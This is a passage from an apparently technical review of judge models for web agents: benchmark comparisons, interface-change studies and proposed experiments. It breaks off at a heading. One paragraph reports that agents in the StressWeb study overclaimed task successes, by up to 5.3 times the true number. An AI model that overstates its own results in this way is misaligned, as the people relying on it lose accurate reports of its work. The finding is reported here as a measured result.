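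Training a judge on verdicts alone lowered its match with the experts' reasons, while rewarding both the verdict and the reasons raised the match from 25% to 37%. WebArbiter's second training stage uses the same algorithm and rewards only the verdict, so it carries the same risk. Its first stage may reduce that risk because it trains the judge to imitate o3, one of the stronger models in this comparison. Wang and colleagues' measure gives no credit for valid reasons that the experts did not mention. It also reflects the quality of a judge's reasons more than their influence on the verdict, since a judge can give the experts' reasons and still decide on other grounds.

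The procedure with fixed notes would be easy to adapt to web pages. Before naming any criteria, the judge would copy the line of the accessibility tree that each action refers to. In the status task, the copied line would show that element 6780 is not "Set status". Copying would not help with the to-do list, where both actions have the same target and the tree does not record what hovering does.

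## Results on ranking benchmarks

A ranking benchmark is a collection of saved pages, each with one correct action and several wrong ones. A judge is scored on how often it ranks the correct action first, so the benchmark can measure how common an error is, which the GitLab cases can't. The two benchmarks for web judges are WebRewardBench, which Kim and colleagues published with their model Web-Shepherd, and WebPRMBench, which Zhang and colleagues published with their model WebArbiter. Each team's model scored highest on its own benchmark.

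### Where the test actions come from

| | WebRewardBench | WebPRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web states | 707 | 707 |
| WebArena states | 69 | 201 |
| AssistantBench states | – | 30 |
| WorkArena states | – | 212 |
| Total | 776 | 1,150 |
| Rejected actions per state | 4 | 4 |
| Models that proposed them | 3 | 10 |

For the Mind2Web part of WebRewardBench, Kim and colleagues took the correct actions from the dataset's human demonstrations. WebArena has no demonstrations, so they recorded their own. A language model then added reasons for the correct actions, as in the training data. The rejected actions came from GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL. The team removed any that were valid alternatives, first with the rules used for the training data and then by hand. Web-Shepherd had already been trained on rejected actions from GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen model.

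WebPRMBench adds AssistantBench, which has open-ended research tasks on real websites, and WorkArena, which has office tasks in ServiceNow, a program that companies use for IT and staff requests. Zhang and colleagues took the correct actions from AgentRewardBench, a collection of attempts by language-model agents that experts had marked as successes or failures. They kept the shortest successful attempts, and annotators cut out any detours. The Mind2Web part is probably an exception, since it has exactly as many states as the one in WebRewardBench and so seems to be the same set. The rejected actions came from ten models, including stronger ones than before, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

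The added parts cover a narrow range of websites. All 212 WorkArena states are on ServiceNow. AssistantBench is supposed to cover varied websites, but most of its 30 states are probably on Google or DuckDuckGo, which account for 25 states in the full benchmark's list of visited sites.

By Zhang and colleagues' own counts, the type of an action gives a weak clue to whether it is correct, although they write that it gives no reliable clue. Typing into a field makes up 20.3% of the correct actions but only 8.3% of the rejected ones, so a typing action is correct about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for an average candidate.

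### Measures and chance levels

WebRewardBench reports step accuracy, trajectory accuracy and the mean reciprocal rank, which also gives partial credit when the correct action comes second or third:

mean reciprocal rank = 100 × (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ

Here *N* is the number of states and rankᵢ is the position of the correct action at state *i*. A correct action ranked first counts 1, second ½, and fifth ⅕. With five candidates in random order, the expected value is 100 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕) / 5 = 45.7.

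WebPRMBench uses two measures:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the judge prefers the correct action / all pairs

best-of-*N* accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ₁ × *w*ᵢ₂ × *w*ᵢ₃ × *w*ᵢ₄

In the second formula, *w* is 1 if the correct action beats that rival and 0 otherwise. For a judge that scores actions one at a time, best-of-*N* accuracy equals step accuracy.

A judge that gives random scores ranks the correct action first at 20% of the states. A pairwise judge that guesses has to choose the correct action in all four comparisons, which happens at 6.25% of the states. Low benchmark scores are therefore not directly comparable between Web-Shepherd, which scores single actions, and WebArbiter, which compares pairs.

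WebPRMBench's overall average gives each of the four environments equal weight. One AssistantBench state therefore counts as much as 24 Mind2Web states.

### What a checklist adds for a prompted judge

On the 69 WebArena states in WebRewardBench, GPT-4o-mini had a mean reciprocal rank of 34.4 without a checklist, which is worse than random order. It ranked the correct action first at only four states, probably because of ties. With a reference checklist, its mean reciprocal rank rose to 60.0, and it ranked the correct action first at 27 states. With the checklist, GPT-4o's mean reciprocal rank also rose, from 59.2 to 69.7, but Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's fell from 54.6 to 52.3.

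Kim and colleagues also gave the judges screenshots, which often made the judges perform worse. When GPT-4o had a reference checklist, its step accuracy on WebArena fell from 53.6% with text alone to 37.7% with a screenshot added.

The two benchmarks can be combined to compare two ways of avoiding ties, using a checklist and making the judge choose between two actions. The table shows how often four prompted models ranked the correct action first on the 707 Mind2Web states. The first two columns average the results from WebRewardBench's three Mind2Web test sets, weighted by size, and the last comes from WebPRMBench.

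| Model | Scores single actions, no checklist | Scores single actions, reference checklist | Compares pairs, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.9% | 41.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 39.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 32.0% | 57.0% |

All four models did better when comparing pairs of actions without a checklist than when scoring single actions with the best available checklist, even though the pairwise test is harder to pass by luck. Comparing these results assumes that both benchmarks use the same rejected actions for these states, which neither team confirms. If they do, much of a checklist's benefit to a prompted judge comes from separating candidates that the judge would otherwise rate the same, which a pairwise question does without a checklist. A comparison between Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter would then test two formats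 as well as two kinds of criteria.

### Web-Shepherd with its own checklists

If Web-Shepherd's checklists contain wrong guesses about unfamiliar sites, using them in place of the reference checklists should lower accuracy more on those sites than on familiar ones. Mind2Web has three test sets that allow this comparison. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Sites | 8B, reference | 8B, own | 3B, reference | 3B, own |
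|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | From the same list as the training sites | 82.4 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 75.4 |
| Cross-website | New sites in familiar categories | 80.4 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 74.3 |
| Cross-domain | New categories of site | 85.9 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 75.3 |
| WebArena | Self-hosted sites | 95.7 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 89.9 |

The 8B model's results on Mind2Web fit the prediction. Using its own checklist lowers its score by 2.1 points on sites from the training list, 4.0 on new sites and 9.2 on new categories of site. The 9.2-point drop is about 38 of 417 states, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the clearest sign in either benchmark that Web-Shepherd's checklists get worse on unfamiliar sites.

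The other results don't fit this pattern. When the 3B model uses its own checklist instead of the reference one, its score drops least on new categories and rises on WebArena. The 8B model gets just one fewer state right on WebArena with its own checklist.

With a reference checklist, the 8B model is no less accurate on new categories of site than on sites from the training list. Its ability to apply a good checklist therefore extends to pages it has never seen, at least within Mind2Web.

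### The fall outside Mind2Web

The strongest statistical support for the claim that checklists are brittle comes from WebPRMBench. WebArbiter-7B has higher best-of-N accuracy than Web-Shepherd-8B on Mind2Web (89.53% vs. 73.69%), WebArena (68.66% vs. 43.88%), AssistantBench (70.00% vs. 30.00%) and WorkArena (70.19% vs. 25.53%). Both models learned from the same data, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Web-Shepherd's "fragile checklists".

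On WorkArena, Web-Shepherd does little better than chance. The 3B version prefers the correct action in exactly half of the pairs there.

If checklists caused the drop, judges trained on the same data without a checklist should show a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues trained several such judges from Qwen2.5-7B to test which parts of their method matter. The table gives best-of-N accuracy in percent.

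| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Mean of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 | 44.0 |
| Imitation of the verdict only | 60.9 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 | 35.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with principles | 88.0 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 42.1 |
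| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 33.1 |

Several of these figures, such as 33.6% on AssistantBench and WebArbiter's 70.19% on WorkArena, don't correspond to a whole number of states. Some runs must have skipped states or averaged several attempts, but the differences discussed here are too large for this to matter.

Training with reinforcement learning alone raises accuracy on Mind2Web from 39.18% to 86.00% but lowers it on WebArena from 42.79% to 35.80%. The judge that reasons without principles scores 94.34% on Mind2Web and 41.50% on WebArena. On average, these two judges score 50 and 52 points lower on the other three environments than on Mind2Web, while Web-Shepherd, which uses a checklist, scores 41 points lower. A drop this large can therefore occur without a checklist.

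GPT-5, which had no special training for this task, scores 62.39% on Mind2Web and 71.64% on WebArena, so the states outside Mind2Web are not harder in general. The judge that reasons without principles beats GPT-5 by 32 points on Mind2Web but trails it by 30 on WebArena. A small model is unlikely to understand Mind2Web's websites so much better than GPT-5 and WebArena's so much worse. The judge has more likely learned what tends to distinguish the labelled answer in data like Mind2Web's, such as the annotators' preferred routes or explanations written in hindsight.

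Peng and colleagues checked 100 random pairs from WebArbiter's training data and found that 30 of the rejected actions were valid alternatives. If this rate holds for all 30,960 rejected actions, about 9,300 are mislabelled. They found 12 such errors in 100 of their own pairs. They had an interest in making the older data look worse, but even half the rate they reported for it would be enough to train a judge to reject some valid actions.

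### What the principles contribute

WebArbiter also falls, by 20 points, but it stays well above the other judges in the table. Writing criteria, or principles, first seems to help a judge on unfamiliar sites, which may explain its lead. WebArbiter and the judge that reasons without principles both learned to imitate written justifications and then went through reinforcement learning. WebArbiter's accuracy is 5 points lower on Mind2Web but 27 points higher on WebArena. Adding principles to reinforcement learning without the imitation stage also helps, by 10 points on WebArena and 14 on WorkArena. These results support WebArbiter's method but are not evidence against checklists, because no judge in these two comparisons uses one.

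Methods other than written criteria can also get this result. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives the judge a separate model's prediction, in words, of the page each action would lead to. Training rewards that model when a third model can use its description to tell the real resulting page from the page that a different action led to. On new examples, the third model picks the right page 80.80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

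The judge is a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on Web-Shepherd's data to give only a verdict, with no checklist or written reasoning. Adding the predictions raises its best-of-N accuracy from 52.73% to 69.15% on WebArena, from 56.67% to 70.00% on AssistantBench and from 52.88% to 62.26% on WorkArena. With them, it matches WebArbiter on WebArena and AssistantBench but trails it by 8 points on WorkArena. The WebArena result overstates the method's benefit, because the prediction model was trained on attempts on WebArena's own sites. The gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that many of the judges' errors come from lacking information about what an action will do, which neither a checklist nor a set of principles provides.

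Part of Web-Shepherd's fall remains unexplained. On AssistantBench and WorkArena, it scores lower than every other judge in the table, including the untrained one. It also scores lower than Qwen3-8B, the base model from which Kim and colleagues trained the 8B version. Peng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge without further training, and it reached 50.75% on WebArena, 56.67% on AssistantBench and 38.21% on WorkArena. Wrong guesses about ServiceNow's menus could explain some of this gap, but so could scoring actions one at a time. WebPRMBench has no reference checklists, so no one can separate these two causes by giving Web-Shepherd a better list.

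### Two very different scores on WebArena

Web-Shepherd-8B ranks the correct action first at 95.7% of the WebArena states in WebRewardBench and at 43.88% of those in WebPRMBench. The sites are the same, so unfamiliar layouts can't explain the 52-point difference.

Sample size doesn't explain the gap between the two sets either. If the states were independent, the margin of error would put the true figure above 85% on WebRewardBench and below 55% on the other set. The 69 states in WebRewardBench come from only about 20 tasks, which makes its 95.7% less certain, but not plausibly by enough to account for a gap that wide.

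Another difference is the source of the checklist. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether Web-Shepherd had to write its own. If it did, this probably lowered its WebArena score by 1.5 points, based on the results above.

They also don't say how they counted ties or how many Web-Shepherd responses they used per action. In Kim and colleagues' tests, using the printed labels from one response instead of the label probabilities from five lowered the 8B model's step accuracy by 19 points on average. A loss of this size would still leave about 30 points unexplained, and the Mind2Web results suggest that the actual loss was smaller. On the 707 Mind2Web states, the model scored 73.69% in WebPRMBench and about 77% with its own checklists in WebRewardBench. A faulty setup should have lowered the Mind2Web score by more than that, unless ties were much more common on WebArena.

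The rejected actions in WebPRMBench may be harder to recognise as wrong, since stronger models proposed some of them. But its WebArena states aren't especially difficult for prompted judges. GPT-4o scores 66.67% on them and 52.62% on Mind2Web. If the rejected actions are harder, it is mainly for judges trained on Web-Shepherd's data, perhaps because these judges learned to recognise the typical mistakes of the few models that supplied their training examples.

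Another possible explanation is that the reasons given for the correct action were written differently. In WebRewardBench, a language model wrote them after the fact, as in the training data. In WebPRMBench, the correct actions on WebArena, AssistantBench and WorkArena come from agents, which normally state their reasons before they act. A judge that has learned to recognise reasons written after the fact would do well on WebRewardBench and Mind2Web, and badly on the other three environments. Web-Shepherd and the two judges without principles show this pattern, but most prompted judges do not.

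This explanation is only a guess, but a researcher could easily test it by removing all the reasons from the 69 states in WebRewardBench and scoring Web-Shepherd again. If accuracy dropped sharply, the original 95.7% would be weak evidence of the model's ability to judge actions. If accuracy stayed high, the rejected actions would be the more likely cause.

### Re-runs and newer models

Web-Shepherd's low scores come from a single set of runs by Zhang and colleagues, whose own model competes with Web-Shepherd. Peng and colleagues report the same figures, as does *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, but both copied them from Zhang and colleagues.

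Peng and colleagues ran many other judges themselves, leaving out the Mind2Web part because it overlaps with the training data. Some of their results differ considerably from Zhang and colleagues' earlier ones. Qwen2.5-3B without further training scored 35.82% on WebArena, compared with 15.42% in the earlier run, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B's scores differed by only 2 points. Small models seem to be sensitive to details of the test, such as the wording of the prompt, and Web-Shepherd's 3B version may be too.

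They also retrained six Qwen models on WebArbiter's first-stage data. The resulting judges' averages over the three environments ranged from 43.5% to 64.6%. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.2%, compared with 59.2% in the original paper, so the first stage roughly replicates. They did not repeat the reinforcement learning stage, which raised the average by another 10 points in the original paper.

The benefit of this training shrinks as the base models improve. It raised Qwen2.5-7B by 11 points and Qwen3-8B by 9, but the newer Qwen3.5-9B by less than 1. On WorkArena, Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 55.66% to 52.36%. None of these judges uses a checklist, so the training data is again the likely cause of the drop.

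Peng and colleagues blame the superficial cues in WebArbiter's pairs, and their own pairs do produce better judges, raising the average for Qwen2.5-3B from 43.5% with WebArbiter's data to 51.3%. But they built a control set without their graph of page elements, and the judge trained on it reached only 42.0%. In about three-quarters of the control pairs, both actions have the same type and a real target, as in their main set. Removing the obvious cues is therefore not enough, and it also matters which wrong actions the judge learns from.

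Zhang and colleagues tested models only up to GPT-5. The next table adds the 2026 models that Peng and colleagues tested. All figures are best-of-N accuracy in percent.

| Judge | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 66.7 | 55.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.7 | 73.3 | 64.2 | 68.7 |
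| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.6 | 63.3 | 58.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 69.7 | 66.7 | 55.7 | 64.0 |
| SurfPRM (Qwen3.5-9B) | 70.7 | 73.3 | 60.9 | 68.3 |
| WebArbiter-7B | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 69.6 |

WebArbiter's published lead of 9.1 points over GPT-5 includes Mind2Web, where similar training data gave it an advantage. Without Mind2Web, it leads GPT-5 by 3.1 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash by less than one. With only 30 AssistantBench states, differences this small could easily be due to chance. WebArbiter still does best on WorkArena, and it is much smaller than the commercial models. But the 2026 models in the table are mostly from their developers' cheaper lines, so stronger models may already outperform it.

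On WebArena, judges from GPT-4o to models released two years later score between 66% and 72%. This may be because some of the benchmark's rejected actions are as good as the correct one, despite the manual review. Even a perfect pairwise judge would have to guess in those cases. If a share *q* of the rejected actions were equally good, it would choose the correct action over all four rejected ones with probability (1 − *q*/2)⁴, which is 71% for *q* = 1/6. Auditing the rejected actions in WebPRMBench, as was done for the training data, would show whether the judges are limited by the labels or still make real mistakes at three states out of ten.

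## Tests in which the interface changes

Both ranking benchmarks use saved pages, so neither can show whether a judge that handles a site well still does so after a redesign. Zhang and colleagues claim that checklists are "brittle under layout and semantic drift". A redesign can also change the steps of a task, which makes three kinds of change:

- **Layout change** moves, regroups or restyles elements but leaves the site's functions as they are.
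- **Semantic drift** changes the meaning of a label, or what an element does.
- **Workflow change** adds, removes or reorders the steps that lead to a function.

### One shop altered in three ways

Suppose the kettle shop gets new colours and bigger buttons. The accessibility tree lists roles and labels, so it stays the same, and a text-only judge receives the same input as before. Its scores can differ only through random sampling. This applies to WebArbiter and to the text-only versions of Web-Shepherd. Kim and colleagues also trained a 3B version of Web-Shepherd that reads screenshots, and new colours could affect its scores.

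If the shop moves its filters to the top of the page, the elements may get new IDs, but the checklist item "Narrow the results" still applies. Only an item that names the old position, such as "Use the filters on the left", becomes false. The move could also hurt a text-only judge, with or without a checklist, if a program shortens long trees and cuts off the part that now holds the filters.

Next, the shop renames its "Kitchen" menu "Home living". The checklist item "Find the kettles" still applies, but "Open the Kitchen category" refers to a link that no longer exists. The judge may still be able to apply the second item by inferring that kettles are probably under "Home living". A change in what an element does is harder to notice. If "Buy now" used to put the kettle in the cart and now charges the customer's card immediately, the tree looks the same as before, so no judge can detect the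 change from the page, whichever criteria it uses.

Finally, the shop adds a confirmation page after "Place order", where the agent can click "Confirm" or "Continue shopping". Checklist items 1 and 2 are complete by this point. If item 3 is "Click 'Place order'", the earlier click has already satisfied it, so both actions score (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 and the judge can't choose between them. If item 3 is "Buy the cheapest suitable kettle", a judge that reads the page should label the item "Yes" for "Confirm" and "In Progress" for "Continue shopping", giving scores of 1 and (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.83.

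The table gives the expected harm to three text-only judges.

| Change to the shop | Checklist of results | Checklist that names elements or steps | Criteria written from the current page |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours, same tree | None | None | None |
| Filters move to the top | Little | Only if an item gives the old position | Little |
| "Kitchen" becomes "Home living" | Little | Likely if an item names "Kitchen" | Little |
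| "Buy now" charges the card at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation page added | Little | Likely if an item assumes the old sequence | Little |

The claim should therefore hold mainly when a checklist names a label or sequence that the site changes. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how many of Web-Shepherd's items name a label or sequence. Web-Shepherd's training favours coarse items, but the GitLab milestone item still named a menu.

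### Why a different site is a different test

Zhang and colleagues describe WebArbiter's judgements as "robust to environment and page variations", but their benchmark figures compare different sites. Between Mind2Web and WorkArena, the layout changes, but so do the tasks, the candidate actions and the underlying model's familiarity with the site. Any of these could lower accuracy, and easier tasks could hide a fall caused by a confusing layout.

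A researcher can instead alter one site and keep the task, the products and the check for success the same. Each page of the original then has a counterpart in the altered version, so the researcher can see which judgements flip. The researcher still needs to check the labels, because a redesign can change which action is best. For example, if the shop removes its "Kitchen" menu, the agent can no longer click it.

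### What altered pages do to agents

Several teams have altered pages in this way since 2025, but they tested agents, not step judges. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different eras of web design. All versions share the same content and 231 goals. Some old versions put the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements, so the changes affect both layout and workflow. People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version.

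The performance of an untrained agent based on Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by 8.1 percentage points between its best and worst interface versions when it read the accessibility tree, and by 18.8 points when it read screenshots with numbered elements. Reading text therefore seems to help a model avoid much of the effect of a redesign, as the restyling argument predicts.

Training on one version had a larger effect. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of agents based on Qwen-3 4B, all reading the accessibility tree.

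| Training data | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The agent trained on version 1 scores 9.4 points higher than the one trained on version 5 when tested on version 1, and 10.4 points lower when tested on version 5. Neither agent is scored against a checklist. Training on five versions helps even on a sixth that the agent had never seen, though this agent also learned from far more data. Like the agents trained on one version, Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter learned from a single snapshot of each site, so a redesign could hurt their performance because of how they were trained.

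*TimeWarp* also shows that well-worded subgoals can still work after a redesign. To collect training data, Ishmam and Marino gave a model the desired answers and had it draft step-by-step plans with checkpoints. People then corrected the drafts using only one version of the sites, and kept out details specific to that version. A teacher model followed the same plans on all six versions and produced successful attempts for 757 of the 768 training tasks. Checklists that a judge writes without the answers or human corrections may work less well.

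*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the changes that *TimeWarp* mixes. It runs eight models on 149 tasks across ten generated websites, with each task run under seven conditions. The score is the share of checkpoints that an agent passes, averaged over the eight models.

| Condition | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% |
| Noise | The page's code contains decoys, hidden elements and split-up text | 49.8% |
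| Failure | Actions fail at random with a probability of 35% | 46.1% |
| Chaos | Elements are rotated, resized or shifted | 45.8% |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Explained double click | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Unexplained double click | The same, but the page doesn't say so | 26.2% |

Agents did far worse when the effect of a click changed than when the page's appearance changed. But few real redesigns make buttons require a double click, so the last two conditions are harsher than ordinary semantic drift. Each model also averaged 79 to 98 steps out of a possible 100 in these two conditions, so many attempts must have run out of steps.

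These results don't apply directly to judges. The agents read screenshots as well as HTML, so rotated elements could confuse them but not a text-only judge. If the page explains the double click, a checklist judge can read the explanation just as well as WebArbiter can; otherwise, either judge could infer the rule only from the history of failed clicks.

The closest evidence of an effect on judges comes from the agents' own reports of success. The agents claimed more successes than they achieved even in the clean condition, and with altered clicks they claimed up to 5.3 times the true number. Deciding whether a task is finished is a form of judging, but the same model acted and judged, without a separate checklist or step scores.

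### Single controls, appearance and faults

Agents can also fail on an altered page because they can't operate a control, even when they know what to do. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of entering a departure date on two versions of a rail site. The agent picks the date from a pop-up calendar in one version and has to type it in the required format in the other. A judge might rank the right action first on both pages while the agent succeeds on only one.

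Their framework is well suited to controlled tests. Six mock sites record events such as "item added to basket", and a program decides success from this record alone. The release has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, of which 82 change exactly one control and nothing in the instruction or the success conditions. The authors define an agent's sensitivity to a control as

success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants

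but the published results don't separate the two groups, so no sensitivity figures exist yet.

*Affora* (2026) reports figures for altered components. In a shop built with Magento, adding a targeted defect cut the successes of three models from 33 to 16 in 216 attempts. Because the success rates are so low, the test can show that components matter, but only roughly how much.

Tests that change a page's appearance mostly involve models that read images. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested whether models can find the element that an instruction describes. Setting the zoom to 70% made models less accurate, even though they had scored over 85% on standard benchmarks. Instructions that identify an element by its position relative to another lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) changed the code of a subscription pop-up,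 its look, or both. Task success did not change for three of six agents, but their success rates may already have been zero, since the paper contrasts them with three agents whose rates were above zero before the changes.

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) left the sites unchanged and interfered with the connection. Their program, placed between the agent and the site, can delay a page by ten seconds, return a server error or block the scripts that make buttons work. They report significant drops in success on three benchmarks. The sensible response to an error page is usually to reload it, but no item on a typical checklist mentions reloading. A checklist judge may therefore score reloading no higher than a pointless click, while a judge that writes new criteria can include recovery from the error. This would be a weakness of fixed checklists, but *WAREX* did not test judges.

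*BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges, but it changes the attempt instead of the page. It damages a correct sequence of tool calls in one of nine ways, such as adding a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and checks whether the judge prefers the original.

No published study seems to have changed the pages while keeping a trained step judge the same, so the claim that redesigns break checklist judges in particular is untested.

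### Drift on live sites

Live-web benchmarks undergo unplanned interface changes. WebCanvas (2024) scored agents at "key nodes", intermediate points that a successful attempt should reach. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, criticises this kind of scoring as vulnerable to site changes. If a shop replaces its cart page with a side panel, an agent can buy the right kettle without reaching a key node on the old page.

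Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 sites and scores finished attempts with a prompted judge called WebJudge. According to *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), WebJudge extracts key requirements, such as "cheapest" or "most recent", from the task description and checks them against selected screenshots and the action history. These requirements are a kind of checklist, but they don't mention the page, so a redesign can't make them false. WebJudge's scores varied little between repeated runs on the same attempts, with an average standard deviation of 1.1%. *An Illusion of Progress?* calls this robustness, but the runs didn't test whether WebJudge can handle redesigned pages.

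*Mind2Web 2* (2025) also leaves intermediate steps unscored and checks only the agent's final answer. Both benchmarks reduce the effect of drift by tying their criteria to the task instead of the page, the opposite of WebArbiter's approach. But a step judge has to score actions before the final result is available.

It is hard to tell how many tasks drift has broken. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reviews how evaluators handled WebVoyager, a no longer maintained set of 643 tasks on live sites. The developers of the agent Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as "impossible", though many were only difficult. The developers of Skyvern, another agent, made some tasks easier, for example by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

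The choice of tasks can change a score considerably. *Back to Basics* (2026) removes 107 WebVoyager tasks, which raises one agent's success rate from 60.3% to 69.2%. Earlier evaluators had listed 48 of these tasks as impossible, and another 16 have outdated wording. The remaining 43 were presumably impossible to complete from the authors' network. The judge had accepted the agent's attempts at 17 of the 107 tasks, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge was wrong about them.

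For Online-Mind2Web, *Back to Basics* found no published list of impossible tasks and removed only 20 tasks, on nine sites that blocked its agent. Removing them raised the agent's success rate only slightly, from 25.7% to 26.1%. Bot checks became more frequent as the agent sent more requests, so a failure on a live site may be due to a bot check rather than the site's layout.

### An experiment that would isolate the checklist

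To test the claim, a researcher could cross two versions of each page with three kinds of judge:

| | Original page | Altered page |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist, written before the task | A | B |
| Checklist rewritten from the current page at every step | C | D |
| No checklist | E | F |

Each letter stands for a judge's step accuracy. All three judges should start from the same base model, train on the same chosen and rejected actions, write feedback before scoring, and score single actions in the same way. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* used a similar control, keeping the training setup fixed and varying only the information about the next page. The rewriting judge should finish its checklist before it receives the candidate actions, so that it can't tailor the items to favor one of them.

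The candidate actions also have to match between the original and altered pages. If one candidate on the original page is ticking "Delivery by Friday", the altered page needs the same action with its new element ID. The test should use saved states instead of live runs, because in a live run the redesign would also change which actions the policy proposes. Removing the policy's stated reasons would keep the judges from relying on them.

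The extra harm from a fixed checklist is

(A − B) − (E − F)

If the fixed-checklist judge falls from 80% to 65% and the judge without a checklist falls from 70% to 66%, the extra harm is 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points. The second difference removes any harm that comes from the base model or the training data. The possible results would mean the following:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The fixed checklist loses much more accuracy than the other two | The claim is right, and rewriting the criteria helps |
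| All three lose about the same | The claim is wrong, and the cause is the model or the training data |
| Both checklists lose more than the judge without one | Checklists are brittle, but rewriting them doesn't help |
| The fixed checklist is less accurate on both pages but loses no more | The checklist is worse in general, not brittle |
| No judge loses accuracy | The claim is wrong for these changes |

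The researcher should run the test separately for each kind of change. Restyling a page without changing its tree is a check on the experiment, since it should not affect text-only judges. Renaming menus should cause a loss mainly at steps where the checklist names the old menu. A similar loss at all other steps would suggest a different cause.

The choice of "original" page also matters. Web-Shepherd's checklist is a guess, so a redesign can make a wrong guess right, as it could in the milestone case. If the helpful and harmful redesigns cancel out, the average loss is zero even though the judge depends heavily on its guesses. The researcher should therefore count flips in both directions. A fourth judge could use a checklist written from the original page. Unlike Web-Shepherd's, this checklist can go out of date when the page changes. *WebOperator* comes close to this design by giving its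 model the opening page.

Suppose a page change switches 15% of each judge's verdicts between correct and wrong, independently for the two judges. Measuring how much more the change harms one judge than the other, to within five percentage points, would then take about 460 pairs of pages. The true number is higher because verdicts on pages from the same task tend to go wrong together. With two or three affected steps per task, the 82 single-control variants from Emelyanov and colleagues would supply at most about 250 pairs. Their sites are in Russian, and most of the variants change how a control works, not the name of a menu or the order of pages. The *TimeWarp* sites are in English and change more extensively, but a researcher would first have to separate the changes in layout, meaning and workflow.

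## Results when a judge guides an agent on live tasks

Both teams tested their judges on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, where a program checks each result, because saved pages can't show whether following a judge's choices leads to more completed tasks. The sites stay the same throughout, so the results don't measure how the judges handle redesigns. But neither judge saw these sites in training, and a judge's mistakes affect later steps because every choice determines the next page.

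### How the search works

Both tests use reward-guided search. At each step, Kim and colleagues sample 20 outputs from the policy, and Web-Shepherd scores the five most frequent actions. Unlike in tree search, the agent never returns to an earlier branch. Zhang and colleagues also use five candidates per step, and WebArbiter picks one through a knockout tournament.

The action that the policy proposed most often has no advantage over the other four, except in a tie. An inaccurate judge can therefore replace an action proposed 15 times with one proposed once. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks the agent completed with each judge.

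| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (23.64%) | 52 (31.52%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 26 (15.76%) | – |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 40 (24.24%) | 44 (26.67%) |
| Web-Shepherd-3B | 53 (32.12%) | 61 (36.97%) |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 57 (34.55%) | 65 (39.39%) |

Guided by Web-Shepherd-8B, GPT-4o-mini completed 18 more tasks than it did alone and five more than the larger GPT-4o did alone. An 18-task gap that large would occur by chance between two independent runs about one time in 35. GPT-4o completed 13 more tasks with Web-Shepherd-8B than without it, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in seven.

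Sampling more actions doesn't help by itself, since GPT-4o-mini did worse when it judged its own candidates without a checklist. But the results include no control in which the agent executes the most frequent of the 20 outputs, so part of Web-Shepherd's gain could come from candidates that are better on average than a single output.

### Recomputing WebArbiter's lead

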